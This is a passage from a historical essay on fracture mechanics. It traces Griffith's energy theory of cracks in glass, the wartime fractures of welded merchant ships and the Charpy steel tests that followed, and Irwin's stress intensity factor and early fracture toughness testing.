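where σ is the stress far from the hole. For a circle, a equals b and the stress triples, as Kirsch had found. For an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, the stress is 21 times higher. As DoITPoMS's *Inglis and the crack tip stress idea*, a teaching page on materials science, points out, the result depends on the shape of the hole and not on its length. A microscopic hole and a large one of the same shape raise the stress equally.

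Griffith ran into this problem while working on fatigue at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory. He wanted to know how filing, grinding or polishing a metal part affected the repeated loads it could bear. Using Inglis's mathematics and measurements on soap films, he calculated that ordinary scratches multiplied the stress by two to six. Most published tests showed that scratches reduced fatigue strength by less than 20 percent, but the loss should have been at least half if the highest stress determined when a part failed. Small scratches also did less harm than large ones, although by the same reasoning a scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should have weakened a one-inch shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper.

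Either the calculated stresses or the rule about the highest stress had to be wrong. Griffith tested the calculation with a soft iron wire about 100 inches long, which he scratched in a spiral with abrasive cloth. Stretching the wire made it twist slightly, because the scratches disturbed the stress at an angle. Above a certain load, the wire stayed partly twisted after he removed the load, so the metal in the scratches must have yielded. This happened at a quarter to a third of the load at which the whole wire yielded. Scratches only a ten-thousandth of an inch deep were therefore enough to multiply the stress by three or four, which meant the calculation was right and the rule was wrong.

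### The energy balance

Griffith therefore asked whether the plate's total energy would fall if the crack grew, rather than how high the stress was at the tip. A stretched plate stores energy, as a spring does. If grips hold its two ends a fixed distance apart, the material on either side of a growing crack relaxes and releases some of this energy. But pulling molecules apart to make the new crack faces takes work, which remains in the faces as surface energy. The crack can grow if the plate releases at least as much energy as the new faces require.

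Suo (2016), in *The Griffith Paper*, gets most of the way to the formula without any difficult mathematics. Let E be the stiffness of the material, meaning the stress divided by the fraction by which it stretches. The stored energy in each unit of volume is proportional to σ²/E. A crack of length 2a relaxes a region whose width and height are both in proportion to a, so in a plate of unit thickness the energy released is some number times σ²a²/E. The full elastic calculation shows that the number is π. The crack has two faces, each of length 2a, so if the surface energy per unit area is γ, the faces cost 4aγ. The total change in energy is

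U = 4aγ − πσ²a²/E.

The cost rises in proportion to the crack length, while the energy released rises with its square. For a short crack the cost is larger, so growth would take more energy than the plate can give up. As a increases, U climbs to a peak and then falls, and beyond the peak the crack runs. At the peak a small increase in a makes no difference to U, so 4γ = 2πσ²a/E, which gives the breaking stress:

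σ = √(2Eγ/πa).

For glass with E = 70 GPa, γ = 1 joule per square metre and a crack 20 micrometres long (a = 10 micrometres), the formula gives a breaking stress of about 67 MPa. A crack four times as long would halve this to about 33 MPa. Unlike Inglis's formula for the stress at the tip, this one depends on the crack's absolute length, so it can explain why small scratches do less harm. It also resolves Wieghardt's paradox, because the energy the plate releases is finite even where the calculated stress is not.

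By the same reasoning, a crack short of the peak should close up. Suo explains that this rarely happens because the two faces are too rough to meet. Mica, however, splits along almost perfectly flat planes. In 1930, the Russian physicist Obreimoff used a glass wedge to split thin sheets from a block of mica, and when he drew the wedge back, the faces stuck together again.

Inglis's older approach could still work if the tip of every crack was about as sharp as the spacing of the atoms allows. A longer crack would then also be more elongated, and Inglis's result would give a breaking stress inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length. Orowan, a Hungarian-born physicist, worked this out in 1934. According to *The Griffith relation* (Munz and Fett, 2015), his formula differs from Griffith's only by a constant factor, or about 25 percent. But Orowan's method requires the radius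 of the crack tip and the strength of the atomic bonds, and both were harder to measure than a surface energy.

### Bursting glass bulbs

Griffith tested his formula on glass, which stays elastic until it breaks and whose surface energy he could estimate. He hung small weights from the middle of thin glass fibres in a furnace at roughly 750 to 900 °C. The soft fibres sagged until their surface tension alone held up the weight, so he could calculate the surface tension from the angle of the sag. He extrapolated these results to room temperature and got a surface energy of 0.54 joules per square metre.

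He then cut cracks in thin glass bulbs and tubes, heated them to 450 °C to relieve the stresses left by the cutting, and burst them with internal pressure. The cracks were several millimetres long, so much longer than the glass's natural flaws that he could ignore those flaws. A bulb with a 3.8 mm crack burst at 6.0 MPa and one with a 22.6 mm crack at 2.5 MPa. The second crack was about six times as long, and the strength was lower by a factor of 2.4, very nearly the square root of six. Griffith also pushed or pulled on the ends of the tubes to vary the stress parallel to the crack, from 4.3 MPa of compression to 2.1 MPa of tension. His theory implied that this stress would make no difference, and the product σ√a varied by only about 7 percent.

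The measured value of σ√a averaged 0.26 MPa√m, close to the 0.29 that Griffith had calculated without any adjustable constants. But he had made a mistake in the stored energy, and he added a note to the paper admitting that the comparison with experiment needed another look. The corrected formula, which he published in 1924 and which is derived above, gives only 0.15, so the glass was almost twice as strong as predicted. For the formula to match the measurements on the bulbs, the surface energy would have to be about 1.75 joules per square metre, more than three times his estimate.

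Griffith blamed the heating, which he thought had blunted the cracks. He repeated the tests, switching off the furnace as soon as it reached 450 °C, and got 0.50, close to the value he wanted. This is not very convincing, since he changed the procedure after seeing that the first answer was too high. Munz and Fett offer a different explanation. A thin wall under pressure bulges outwards around a crack and opens it further than in a flat plate. Allowing for this, they get an energy of about 9 joules per square metre, and others have measured 4.4 to 5.6 on a similar glass. The energy needed to crack glass is therefore several times its surface energy. These corrections do not affect the square-root rule, which does not depend on the value of γ. To predict the strength itself, a designer would do better to measure the energy by breaking cracked glass than to infer it from hot fibres.

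Griffith never published the derivation of his corrected formula, and several later attempts to derive it contained errors. Munz and Fett credit Sneddon with the first sound derivation, in 1946.

### Fine fibres and invisible flaws

Griffith pulled on ordinary glass rods with no visible cracks, and they broke at about 170 MPa. From his bursting tests, he concluded that the rods must contain flaws about 5 micrometres long. If so, very thin fibres should be stronger, because a fibre cannot contain a flaw wider than itself.

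Griffith drew fibres by hand from glass heated to at least 1,400 °C, left them for about 40 hours, and broke each one several times to get rid of its weakest places. He hung each remaining half-inch piece from one arm of a balance and ran water into a beaker on the other until the piece snapped. A rod 1 mm thick had broken at 170 MPa. A fibre of about 0.1 mm broke at 290 MPa, and one of 0.0033 mm at 3,400 MPa, twenty times the strength of the rod. He extended the trend to a fibre one molecule thick and got about 11,000 MPa, roughly what he expected of flawless glass.

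Freshly drawn fibres were even stronger for their size. Those up to half a millimetre thick could withstand between 1,500 and 6,200 MPa for a few seconds, but they lost most of this strength within hours. Griffith thought that molecules inside the glass were slowly lining up into weak sheets, and that the surface might be exceptionally strong. By 1924 he had noticed that a strong silica rod lost its strength as soon as he rubbed it lightly with another solid, and he now blamed tiny surface cracks for silica's weakness. He had been wrong about where such flaws came from, but this did not affect his formula, which used their length and not their origin.

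Nobody could see the flaws in glass, because the gap between their faces was only about a tenth of the wavelength of light. Cotterell considers that Orowan's 1933 experiment with mica settled whether flaws weakened brittle materials. Sheets of mica normally broke at 200 to 300 MPa. Orowan used grips much narrower than the sheet, which loaded only a strip down the middle and kept the stress away from the cracked edges. The mica then withstood more than 3,000 MPa. In 1935 Andrade and Martindale found the first direct evidence of surface cracks in glass by chance, while studying thin metal films.

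### Why engineers did not use it

The physicist G. I. Taylor called Griffith's treatment "the first real advance in understanding the strength of materials", but engineers largely ignored it until around 1950. Cotterell remembers that when he was an undergraduate in the early 1950s, he was taught five theories of strength without any real explanation of them.

Part of the reason may be how Griffith presented it. He wrote that the main interest for engineers was the prospect of enormously stronger materials, and he ranked second the discovery that the usual strength calculations could be seriously wrong. He later moved to work on gas turbines and jet engines.

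But the main reason was that the formula gave far too low a strength for steel. Metals have surface energies of about 1 joule per square metre, and steel has a stiffness of about 200 GPa. With these values, the formula gives a breaking stress of about 11 MPa for a steel plate with a crack 2 mm long. The Board of Trade had allowed about seven times that stress in wrought-iron railway bridges, many of which must have contained flaws of that size.

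The formula fails because steel yields at the crack tip. Before the crack can advance, the metal around it has to stretch permanently, which takes far more energy than making the new surfaces, roughly 2,000 times as much in low-carbon steel near 0 °C. That estimate dates from the late 1940s, when Irwin and Orowan added the energy of permanent stretching to Griffith's balance. Erdogan notes that the yielding also seemed to rule out the whole method, because Griffith had assumed a perfectly elastic material with infinite stress at the tip.

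Tests on small pieces did not show that the theory could be repaired. If the energy is 2,000 times higher, the breaking stress is about 45 times higher, and the plate with the 2 mm crack should break at around 500 MPa. An ordinary steel yields at perhaps half that, so the test piece stretches instead, and its strength appears to have little to do with the crack. With a 20 mm crack, the breaking stress falls to about 160 MPa, below the yield stress, and the plate can snap while most of it is still elastic. A laboratory needed wide plates and a very powerful machine to see this. Docherty recognised a size effect in steel in 1932, but Cotterell thinks most people did not appreciate it because laboratory specimens covered such a small range of sizes.

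Engineers therefore had a theory of the right form some twenty years before they had the number they needed to apply it to steel. Griffith could find a value for glass by watching hot fibres sag, but the same experiment on steel would have given only the surface energy, a tiny part of the total energy needed to extend a crack. Engineers could in principle have calculated the total from the stress at which a large cracked plate broke. But anyone who did so while still taking γ to be surface energy would have got a value thousands of times too high for surface energy, and would probably have concluded that Griffith was wrong.

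## The fractured welded ships, 1942–1958

Few laboratories could break steel plates wide enough to test Griffith's theory, but in the winter of 1942–43 plates that wide began to break in American merchant ships. The tanker *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in January, and the tanker *Esso Manhattan* did the same off New York in March. Two cargo ships also broke in half in North Atlantic storms, and their crews abandoned them.

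The United States was building merchant ships by the thousand to a few standard designs, including the Liberty ship, a slow cargo carrier, and the T2, an oil tanker. The yards welded these hulls, whereas earlier builders had riveted theirs. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate because the next plate is a separate piece of steel. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack can run across the deck and down both sides. According to TWI, a British welding research organisation, the steel in the *Schenectady* was of a quality known to be acceptable in riveted ships.

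Investigators of the ships had much more evidence than the Victorian engineers, who had collected broken axles without knowing how many sound ones were still running. The investigators knew how many ships had entered service and how long each had been afloat, and ships of one type were nearly identical. Many fractured ships also reached port, some in two halves, so laboratories could test the steel.

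### Counting ships and counting fractures

Published counts of the fractures differ widely, mostly because some count ships and others count incidents. The Secretary of the Navy convened a Board of Investigation under Harvey F. Johnson, which considered 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970 of them, about one in five, had fractured somewhere (U.S. Navy, *Final report of a Board of investigation*, 1947, dated July 1946). *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) gives the Board's figures for the worst cases. In 25 ships a fracture ran all the way across the bottom or the strength deck, the deck that carries most of the load when the hull bends. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died. *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, a collection of lecture transcripts, adds that four of the eight broke in two and crews abandoned the other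 four. One lecture calls all 4,700 ships Liberties, but the total included tankers.

The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, gave figures that look quite different. Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, count 132 major casualties and more than 1,300 less serious ones between November 1942 and March 1946. A casualty is an incident of structural damage, and one ship could have several, which probably explains why there were more than 1,400 casualties but only 970 damaged ships. "Major" evidently covers much more than the 25 complete fractures. Williams and Ellinger also count at least 15 ships that broke in two or were lost, but over a longer period, January 1942 to June 1947.

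Other figures cover only part of the fleet or different years. Time magazine reported serious failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by 1 February 1944, or 3.2 percent. *Fracture Analysis Diagram Procedures for the Fracture-Safe Engineering Design of Steel Structures* (Pellini and Puzak, 1975) gives round numbers of 5,000 ships and 1,000 with fractures for 1942–46, but its count of 200 serious fractures runs to 1952. The best figure for the chance that a welded ship fractured at all is the Board's 970 in 4,694, and the best for the chance of losing the ship is eight in 4,694, or about one in 590.

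The fleet was also large enough to calculate fracture rates for different conditions. Most fractures happened in cold weather, but the ships might simply have spent most of their time in cold water, so Pellini and Puzak compared the number of fractures with the months of service at each temperature. There were no fractures above 70°F (21°C), and the number of ship-months per fracture fell rapidly as the temperature dropped from 70 to 30°F. The cold, or something that went with it, was making the ships more likely to break.

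### Keeping the broken steel

Officials and shipbuilders examined the two broken tankers, traced both fractures to welded joints, and sent pieces of the plates to the Bureau of Standards. In November 1943 the Coast Guard required samples of the fractured plates to be sent to the Bureau whenever a repair removed steel from a fractured ship. Repair yards would presumably have scrapped most of this steel otherwise. By July 1947 the Bureau had samples from 60 ships, ranging from a disc two inches across to nearly a ton of steel.

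In the conclusions Cushing quotes, the Board blamed the fractures on notches together with steel that was "notch sensitive at operating temperatures". Notch-sensitive steel absorbs little energy before breaking when it contains a notch. The Board also found that the existing specifications did not exclude such steel. It considered the overall strength of the ships satisfactory, so it did not call for heavier hulls.

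The Ship Structure Committee, which *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) dates to 1946, continued the research after the Board. Its members were the Army, the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission, which had ordered the ships, and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets rules for building them. The committee that paid for the tests therefore included the people who bought, inspected and approved ships. The Navy had funded the work on the plates until July 1946, and the Bureau kept it going part-time until the Committee provided more money a year later. The Committee sent numbered copies of the 1949 report to steel companies, universities and government laboratories, and 25 to the British. Williams's *Investigation of fractured steel plates removed from welded ships* (1957) was the sixth progress report on the work.

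### Where cracks began and where they stopped

Williams and Ellinger analysed plates from 48 of the 60 ships. They left out the others mainly because the samples were too small, too thin, badly damaged or of uncertain origin. Most of the 48 ships were less than three years old when they cracked, but the ages ranged from a minute after launching to more than seventeen years. Most of the fractures happened between 30 and 40°F (−1 to 4°C), and the warmest one they could date with confidence happened at 56°F (13°C).

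The broken edges carried V-shaped ridges that pointed back towards the start of the crack. Williams and Ellinger followed these ridges and traced every fracture they examined to a notch. Some fractures began at the square corner of a cargo hatch, some at a ladder opening that a worker had cut roughly with a torch, and some at a tiny blob of weld metal. They found no marks of fatigue in the hull plates and only one small fatigue crack in a weld. Because the hulls were not failing from fatigue, S–N curves were little help.

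Sound ships had notches too, so notches alone did not explain the fractures. Williams and Ellinger needed to compare the plates that failed with plates that had been exposed to similar conditions and survived. They sorted the fractured plates into three groups: those in which a fracture began, those it passed through, and those in which it stopped. Plates from an undamaged ship might have survived only because no crack ever reached them. The third group made a better comparison because a running crack, which is about the sharpest notch there is, had entered each plate and stopped. The three groups had also failed at nearly the same average temperatures, so the cracks had not stopped simply because the weather was warmer.

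Steelmakers' existing tests did not separate the groups. Buyers had required a tensile strength of about 400 to 480 MPa, and most of the fractured plates would probably have passed. Chemical analysis was not much better, since the manganese content ranged from 0.33 to 0.54 percent in the nine plates with the lowest transition temperatures and from 0.29 to 0.53 percent in the nine with the highest. The ratio of manganese to carbon was a slightly better guide. A minimum ratio of 1.8 would have rejected 24 of the 36 more brittle plates, but also 12 of the 36 tougher ones.

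The Charpy test did separate them. In this test, a pendulum breaks a small notched bar with one blow, and the machine measures the energy the bar absorbs. Williams and Ellinger usually broke four bars from a plate at each temperature, after keeping them in a bath at that temperature for at least 20 minutes. They defined the transition temperature as the temperature at which the average energy fell to 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules). They based this practical choice on experience and on the minimum in an American boiler code. It also meant they didn't have to judge by eye whether a broken surface looked brittle.

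Among plates less than 3/4 inch thick, those where fractures began had an average energy of 5.9 foot-pounds at the temperature of the ship's failure, and those where fractures stopped averaged 12.2. The average transition temperature was 112°F (44°C) for the plates where fractures began and 53°F (12°C) for those where they stopped. In thicker plates the energies were 7.0 and 11.0 foot-pounds, and the transition temperatures differed by 27°F. Apart from one ship damaged by an underwater explosion, no fracture began in a plate with a transition temperature below 69°F. Since none of the reliably dated fractures happened above 56°F, these plates were all well below their transition temperatures when they broke.

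One ship allowed an unusually close comparison between two plates. A crack started in a faulty weld between them, turned into one, and then ran almost parallel to the weld, within three inches of it. Both plates were at 42°F that day and presumably under much the same load, but the one that cracked was weaker, absorbing 13.0 foot-pounds at that temperature compared with 25.4 for the other.

The results for individual plates varied widely, and the groups overlapped. Williams and Ellinger point out that these were not controlled experiments. They did not know the forces on each plate, how much the surrounding structure supported it, or what stresses welding had left in it. A crack can also stop because it runs into a region of lower stress, and one of the fractures they describe ended at a bollard that stiffened the deck. They seem right to call the plates where fractures began "definitely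 more notch sensitive" but to say only that toughness may have helped to stop the cracks elsewhere.

The sample also had gaps. Ships that sank usually left nothing to test. When a fracture began inside a bad weld, Williams and Ellinger did not count the plates beside it as the source of the fracture, although TWI says that half of the fractures in T2 tankers started in welds away from any abrupt change in the structure. They also had no comparable set of plates from ships that never cracked. Pellini and Puzak's data suggest that such ships contained plenty of brittle steel. At 30°F, about half of the wartime ship steels were below their nil-ductility temperature, at which even a small crack can break a plate before it bends appreciably. Most ships survived anyway, so brittle steel was not enough to break a ship without a bad notch and a sufficient load.

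The test was sensitive to notch depth. The Bureau's workshop once accidentally cut a set of notches 0.008 inch too shallow, and at 30°F the bars absorbed 56 percent more energy than standard ones from the same plate. This difference was about as large as the one between the thick plates where fractures began and those where they stopped. The main results came from standard bars, but two laboratories with slightly different cutting tools could easily have got different results from the same steel.

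### Repairs before a theory

The Bureau had recommended repairs long before it finished the comparison. In May 1943, four months after the *Schenectady* broke, it advised the Coast Guard to improve the welding and replace angular corners with curves. Rankine had given similar advice about the shoulders of railway axles in 1843. In August the Bureau reported that nothing in the *Esso Manhattan*'s design would have stopped a crack once it started. Because any ship might have a defective weld, the Bureau suggested adding barriers to stop cracks from spreading.

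The barrier shipyards adopted was a long slot in the deck or upper side plating, covered by a riveted strap. A crack stopped at the slot because it had no more metal to run through, while the strap held the two sides together. Yards could fit these crack arrestors to ships already in service, and Williams and Ellinger call them very effective. Because the slots worked, they concluded that the cracks apparently needed continuous metal to spread. If the cracks had spread because each broken part shifted its load onto the next, a slot should have made little difference.

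The Board concluded in 1946 that changes to existing ships, better designs and better shipyard practice had together curbed the "serious epidemic" of fractures. Because yards made these changes at about the same time, the improvement does not show how much each contributed. Still, engineers made the ships much safer without being able to calculate when a ship would break.

The *Capitan*, a small tanker newly sold to Argentina, broke in two under tow in December 1948. The air temperature had dropped from 69 to 34°F in twelve hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, found that something had earlier bumped a steel rail along the top of the hull, leaving cracks where two welds lay close together. Corrosion indicated that the ship had been sailing with these cracks for some time. One of them ran through the hull on a cold night in rough seas.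 The Ship Structure Committee told the Argentine embassy that the crew could not have foreseen or prevented the break. It recommended riveted straps for existing ships, but called them "only a defensive solution".

### Breaking a plate at low stress

Some ships had clearly broken at average stresses well below yield, but laboratories still could not reproduce this. Cold plates of sound steel, even with long, sharp notches, generally held until the whole section between the notches had begun to yield. The exceptions involved a violent blow at the notch or a patch of artificially embrittled metal. Some engineers concluded that every ship that broke must have been under high stress after all.

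Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958), in *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, suspected that the test plates were in too good a condition, because shipyards bend, cut and weld steel, and each of these can reduce its ability to stretch. Williams and Ellinger had already seen the effect in one steel, whose transition temperature rose from 66 to 112°F after it was stretched by 2 percent and then kept at 212°F for two hours.

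Mylonas and colleagues cut notches in the sides of steel plates ten inches square and 3/4 inch thick, then squeezed the plates until the metal at the roots of the notches deformed permanently. They kept the plates in a freezer at −25°F to limit ageing, then pulled them apart at roughly −5 to −10°F. They increased the load steadily, without impact, and used steel hinges at each end to keep the pull central. One plate broke at an average stress of 83 MPa, only 36 percent of the steel's original yield stress. Two plates they had not squeezed carried 110 percent of the yield stress without breaking. However, several squeezed plates also held beyond yield.

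This was the first time anyone had produced such low-stress fractures in unwelded plate under controlled conditions. Other researchers had already done so in welded plates by cutting the notches before welding. Mylonas and colleagues thought the cause was the same, because a cooling weld shrinks and severely strains the metal at an existing notch. If so, the ships could have broken under ordinary loads. Showing this took fifteen years from the *Schenectady*'s fracture, and shipbuilders had changed their designs long before then.

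The experiment also seemed to contradict Griffith's formula, which predicts that a longer crack needs less stress to run. In some plates a crack started in the squeezed metal at 10 to 40 percent of the yield stress, ran a short way and stopped. The plate then held at 90 percent or more, even though the crack was now longer. Mylonas and colleagues concluded that energy theories were useless for predicting how a fracture starts, or did not apply to it. This goes too far, because Griffith's formula assumes a uniform material, and their cracks began in damaged metal and stopped in sound metal. If sound metal takes much more energy to crack, an energy theory would also predict that the cracks stop there.

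### What 15 foot-pounds left out

The 15 foot-pound rule was useful for choosing ship steel. Mylonas and colleagues say that the statistical link between Charpy results and service fractures helped engineers select better steels and greatly reduce brittle fracture. Pellini and Puzak say that lowering the nil-ductility temperature of ship steel by about 30°F was enough to deal with the wartime problem. Designing every ship to stop a running crack would have required a reduction of about 60°F and a much more expensive steel.

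The rule did not hold for other steels. Pellini and Puzak describe an alloy-steel pressure vessel that cracked spontaneously in a workshop at about 60°F, although its steel absorbed 20 foot-pounds at that temperature. A 100-ton vessel, whose steel absorbed 18 foot-pounds, split at 70°F from a fatigue crack only an eighth of an inch deep. Both steels would have passed the test. At their nil-ductility temperatures they absorbed 30 foot-pounds or more, compared with 10 for the steel of one wartime tanker, so the same absorbed energy did not indicate the same resistance to brittle fracture in each steel.

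The rule could mislead even for later ship steels. In January 1972 a tank barge less than a year old broke almost in half at Port Jefferson, New York. Its deck was at 46°F, but tests of the fractured plates put their 15 foot-pound temperatures between −30 and 30°F. NTSB's *Marine Casualty Report* (1973) concluded that the Charpy test had overestimated the margin of safety. The builders had also relied on welded strips of supposedly tougher steel instead of riveted crack arrestors, and the crack ran straight through the strips. *Structural Integrity in Merchant Ships* argues that other factors mattered more than notch toughness in this fracture, which would be another reason not to judge a ship's safety by a Charpy result alone.

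The rule also did not specify how large a crack a ship could tolerate. In 1947 the tanker *Ponaganset* broke in two at a dock in Boston. The fracture began at a mark where a welder had touched an electrode to the deck, and the cracks around such marks are typically only 3 to 6 mm long. Pellini and Puzak also investigated a cast-steel press cylinder that stayed in service until a fatigue crack in it reached 42 cm. The two steels had nearly the same yield strength, and each absorbed 8 foot-pounds at the temperature at which it broke. The general stress was also similar, about 90 MPa in the cylinder and perhaps 80 to 100 MPa in the ship's deck.

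Pellini and Puzak attribute the difference to stresses left by welding, which can come close to the yield stress in a small area around the weld. But the Board had decided that these locked-in stresses did not contribute materially to the failures, and Mylonas and colleagues thought that they usually mattered little. The Charpy test could not settle the question, because every bar has the same notch and none of the structure's stresses. An inspector who had found the cracks in the *Capitan*'s rail could have learned from the test that the steel was dangerous in the cold, but would have needed the steel's fracture toughness to determine whether those cracks were large enough to break the ship.

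## One number for any crack, 1946–1968

George Irwin, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, spent the war measuring how projectiles penetrate armour. In test firings he saw thick plates chip and crack, although small bars of the same steel were ductile in the Charpy test. *George R. Irwin* (Dally, 2002) reports that Irwin correctly attributed this to the size of the plates and the speed of loading. In July 1946, according to the University of Illinois' *George Rankin Irwin*, he took over the laboratory's work on brittle fracture, then about five years old. While other researchers were sorting ship steels by the energy a standard bar absorbed, Irwin turned to the stresses and deformation at the tip of the crack.

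### Plastic work in place of surface energy

Griffith's formula gave strengths far too low for steel because it left out the energy needed to deform the metal at the crack tip. Orowan's X-ray measurements revealed this deformation. Even where low-carbon steel had broken with hardly any visible stretching, the metal just beneath the fracture surface had deformed permanently. Cotterell describes how Irwin used Orowan's figures for the depth of this layer to estimate the energy that went into deforming it. In 1948 Irwin proposed adding this plastic work, γₚ, to the surface energy γ in Griffith's formula:

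σ = √(2E(γ + γₚ)/πa).

Orowan published the same idea a little later. According to Erdogan, Orowan estimated that γₚ is about a thousand times the surface energy γ in typical metals, so engineers can ignore γ.

That left the objection that Griffith had calculated the energy supply for a perfectly elastic plate. In the early 1950s, Irwin answered that the calculation still works if the yielded zone is very small compared with the crack. Nearly all the energy then comes from the elastic metal further out, where the stresses are almost the same as if nothing had yielded. An elastic calculation can therefore give the right energy supply even though it is wrong at the tip.

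Treating the energy needed to extend a crack as a property of the material also required an assumption, that the yielded zone stays roughly the same size and shape while the crack advances. Each new square millimetre of crack then takes the same amount of energy. Later tests showed that this is not true of every metal. Alan Wells, a British welding researcher, measured the plastic work without relying on the formula. He placed a thermocouple near the path of a fast crack, recorded the wave of heat that spread from it, and used that record to calculate the energy the crack had used.

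Irwin gave the supply side of the balance its own symbol. The energy release rate, G, is the elastic energy made available per unit area of new crack. For a crack of length 2a through a wide plate it is

G = πσ²a/E,

and the crack runs when G reaches a critical value, Gc. Irwin chose the letter in honour of Griffith, and at first used a Gothic one that was hard to reproduce in print. An engineer can find Gc by breaking a cracked specimen, without knowing how the energy divides between surfaces, heat and anything else.

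### The same field at every crack tip

G was still awkward to calculate because it required an elastic solution for the whole body, and each new shape of part or crack needed its own solution. Irwin found that he could calculate G from the small region around the crack tip instead.

Several people had already calculated the stresses there for particular cracks. In 1946 the mathematician Sneddon compared a straight crack through a plate with a disc-shaped crack buried in a solid, and found that the stresses near their edges differed only by a factor of 2/π. But he wrongly thought that one of the stresses around the disc had no counterpart in the plate, and he seems to have missed how general the pattern was. Irwin recognised that all cracks in elastic bodies share it. Close to the tip of a crack that the load is pulling open, the stress is

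σ = K/√(2πr) × f(θ),

where r is the distance from the tip and θ the angle from the line of the crack. The function f is the same for every such crack. Only K, the stress intensity factor, depends on the load, the crack's length and the shape of the part. If K is 50 MPa√m, for example, the stress pulling the metal apart is about 630 MPa at a point 1 mm ahead of the tip and half that at 4 mm, whether the crack is in a ship's deck or a laboratory bar. Cracks whose faces slide over each other have their own versions of f and K.

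The infinite stress that had puzzled Wieghardt is still there at r = 0. Suo (2014), in *Crack-Tip Field*, calls it an artefact of the idealised model and adds that the mathematics was well known long before Irwin. Irwin changed how it was used. He took the multiplier K as the measure of how severely the load was straining the tip, rather than comparing the stress there with the material's strength.

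For most practical purposes, engineers write

K = Yσ√(πa),

where Y is a number that depends on the geometry. It is 1 for a crack through a wide plate and 2/π for the buried disc, with a as the disc's radius. Handbooks list Y for many other shapes, so the hard mathematics has to be done only once for each.

K and G are two ways of measuring the same thing. Suppose someone presses the last tiny stretch of a crack shut again. The work this takes equals the energy released when that stretch opened, and it depends on the stress ahead of the tip multiplied by the gap behind it. The stress is proportional to K and the gap to K/E, so the work is proportional to K²/E. The full calculation for a thin plate gives exactly

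G = K²/E.

In thick steel, where the metal cannot contract sideways, G is about 9 percent lower.

Irwin set out this description in 1957 in *Analysis of Stresses and Strains Near the End of a Crack*. The letter K came from his colleague Kies, who had worked with him on acrylic plastic stretched while hot. Kies noticed that the breaking stress for a given crack depended only on the product of Gc and E. The Boeing engineers who had started the acrylic work began using the square root of that product, which they named Kc and called the fracture toughness.

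### From the specimen to the structure

If two cracks in the same metal have the same K, the elastic stresses around their tips are the same, and so is the small yielded zone inside. A specimen with a crack of half-length 5 mm at 400 MPa and a structure with a crack of half-length 20 mm at 200 MPa both have a K of about 50 MPa√m, so if the crack in the specimen runs at that value, the one in the structure should too. The Reynolds number provides the same kind of similitude between a wind-tunnel model and a full-size aircraft. For the comparison between cracks to hold, the temperature and speed of loading must match, and both pieces must be large enough for the yielded zone to stay small.

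The critical crack length follows directly. Take a steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m, a working stress of 200 MPa and a crack through a wide plate, so that Y = 1. The crack runs when

a = (1/π)(50/200)² = 0.020 m,

which is a half-length of about 20 mm, or 40 mm from tip to tip. If the toughness is only 25 MPa√m, the half-length falls to about 5 mm. Both steels might have the same yield strength and pass the same check with a factor of safety. But an inspection that reliably finds cracks 15 mm long would protect the first plate and not the second.

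Changes of this size are realistic. *Fracture Toughness and Critical Crack Sizes for the Space Shuttle Solid Rocket* (1995) reports tests on steel cut from booster cases. The average toughness was 120.3 MPa√m at room temperature and 87.6 MPa√m at −30 °C. At the same stress, the critical crack in the cold steel would be just over half as long as at room temperature.

### Rocket cases and thin sheet

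The method was least useful for ordinary ship plate, the steel that had caused the alarm, because it yields so easily that the yielded zone at the crack tip is often too large for an elastic calculation. Cotterell thinks this is why the subject developed in America, where the makers of rocket motors used very strong steels. European researchers mostly studied the change from ductile to brittle behaviour in weaker steels.

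Designers of aircraft and missiles wanted strong alloys to save weight, including steels that yielded only above about 1,400 MPa. Davis (1971), in *An Application of Fracture Concepts to the Prediction of Critical Length*, explains that such alloys often broke at small flaws, at stresses well below those the design allowed. In some parts of an aircraft, a second member can carry the load if the first one cracks. A landing gear usually has no room for a second member, so its designer needs to know how large a crack the metal can withstand. Srawley and Brown (1965), in *Fracture Toughness Testing*, report that fractures of important structures had started at cracks ranging from a few thousandths of an inch in some of the strongest steels to more than a foot across in a weak steel casting.

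In February 1959 the National Research Council held a symposium on materials for solid-fuel rocket casings. One paper dealt with motor chambers that had failed under water pressure during testing for Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. Another was *Fracture Mechanics Theory and Its Application to Analysis of Fractures of Rocket Chambers*. Laboratories had several ways to test sheet metal for toughness, but *Current Tests for Evaluating Fracture Toughness of Sheet Metals at High Strength Levels*, a Battelle Memorial Institute report from about this time, says that none was an accepted standard and that very little evidence linked the results to the performance of real pressure vessels.

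The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) writes the test methods that buyers and sellers of materials use in contracts. In 1959 it set up a special committee on fracture testing. According to ASTM's *References and Conference Proceedings Towards the Understanding of Fracture Mechanics* (1985), the committee's task was to find a way to measure the fracture resistance of thin sheet that broke without warning, at lower stresses than its ordinary properties suggested. NASA staff took part from the beginning.

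### Agreeing on a test

In a toughness test, the operator slowly pulls a cracked specimen apart until the load stops rising and the crack runs, then calculates G or K from the load and the crack length at that moment. Srawley and Brown at NASA insisted on defining the critical point this way. Some researchers instead used the phrase "onset of rapid crack propagation", which two laboratories could easily interpret differently.

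Cracks usually grow a little before they spread rapidly, and uncertainty about their length when rapid growth began was the largest source of error. Experimenters tracked the growth by filming the specimen, measuring its electrical resistance or listening for noises. To see the shape of the crack front inside the metal, they stopped the test early, heated the specimen so that the crack surfaces changed colour, and broke it open.

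The hardest problem was that Gc changed with thickness. In an aluminium alloy used in aircraft, it rose as specimens got thicker, peaked, and then fell to a steady lower value. The effect also appeared in specimens cut to different thicknesses from the same plate, so it was not caused by changes in the metal from rolling it thinner. Near a free surface the metal can contract sideways, so it yields over a larger zone and takes more energy to crack. Deep inside a thick plate, the surrounding metal prevents this contraction, so the zone is smaller. The fracture surface also changed with thickness, from slanted in thin sheets to almost square across in thick plates.

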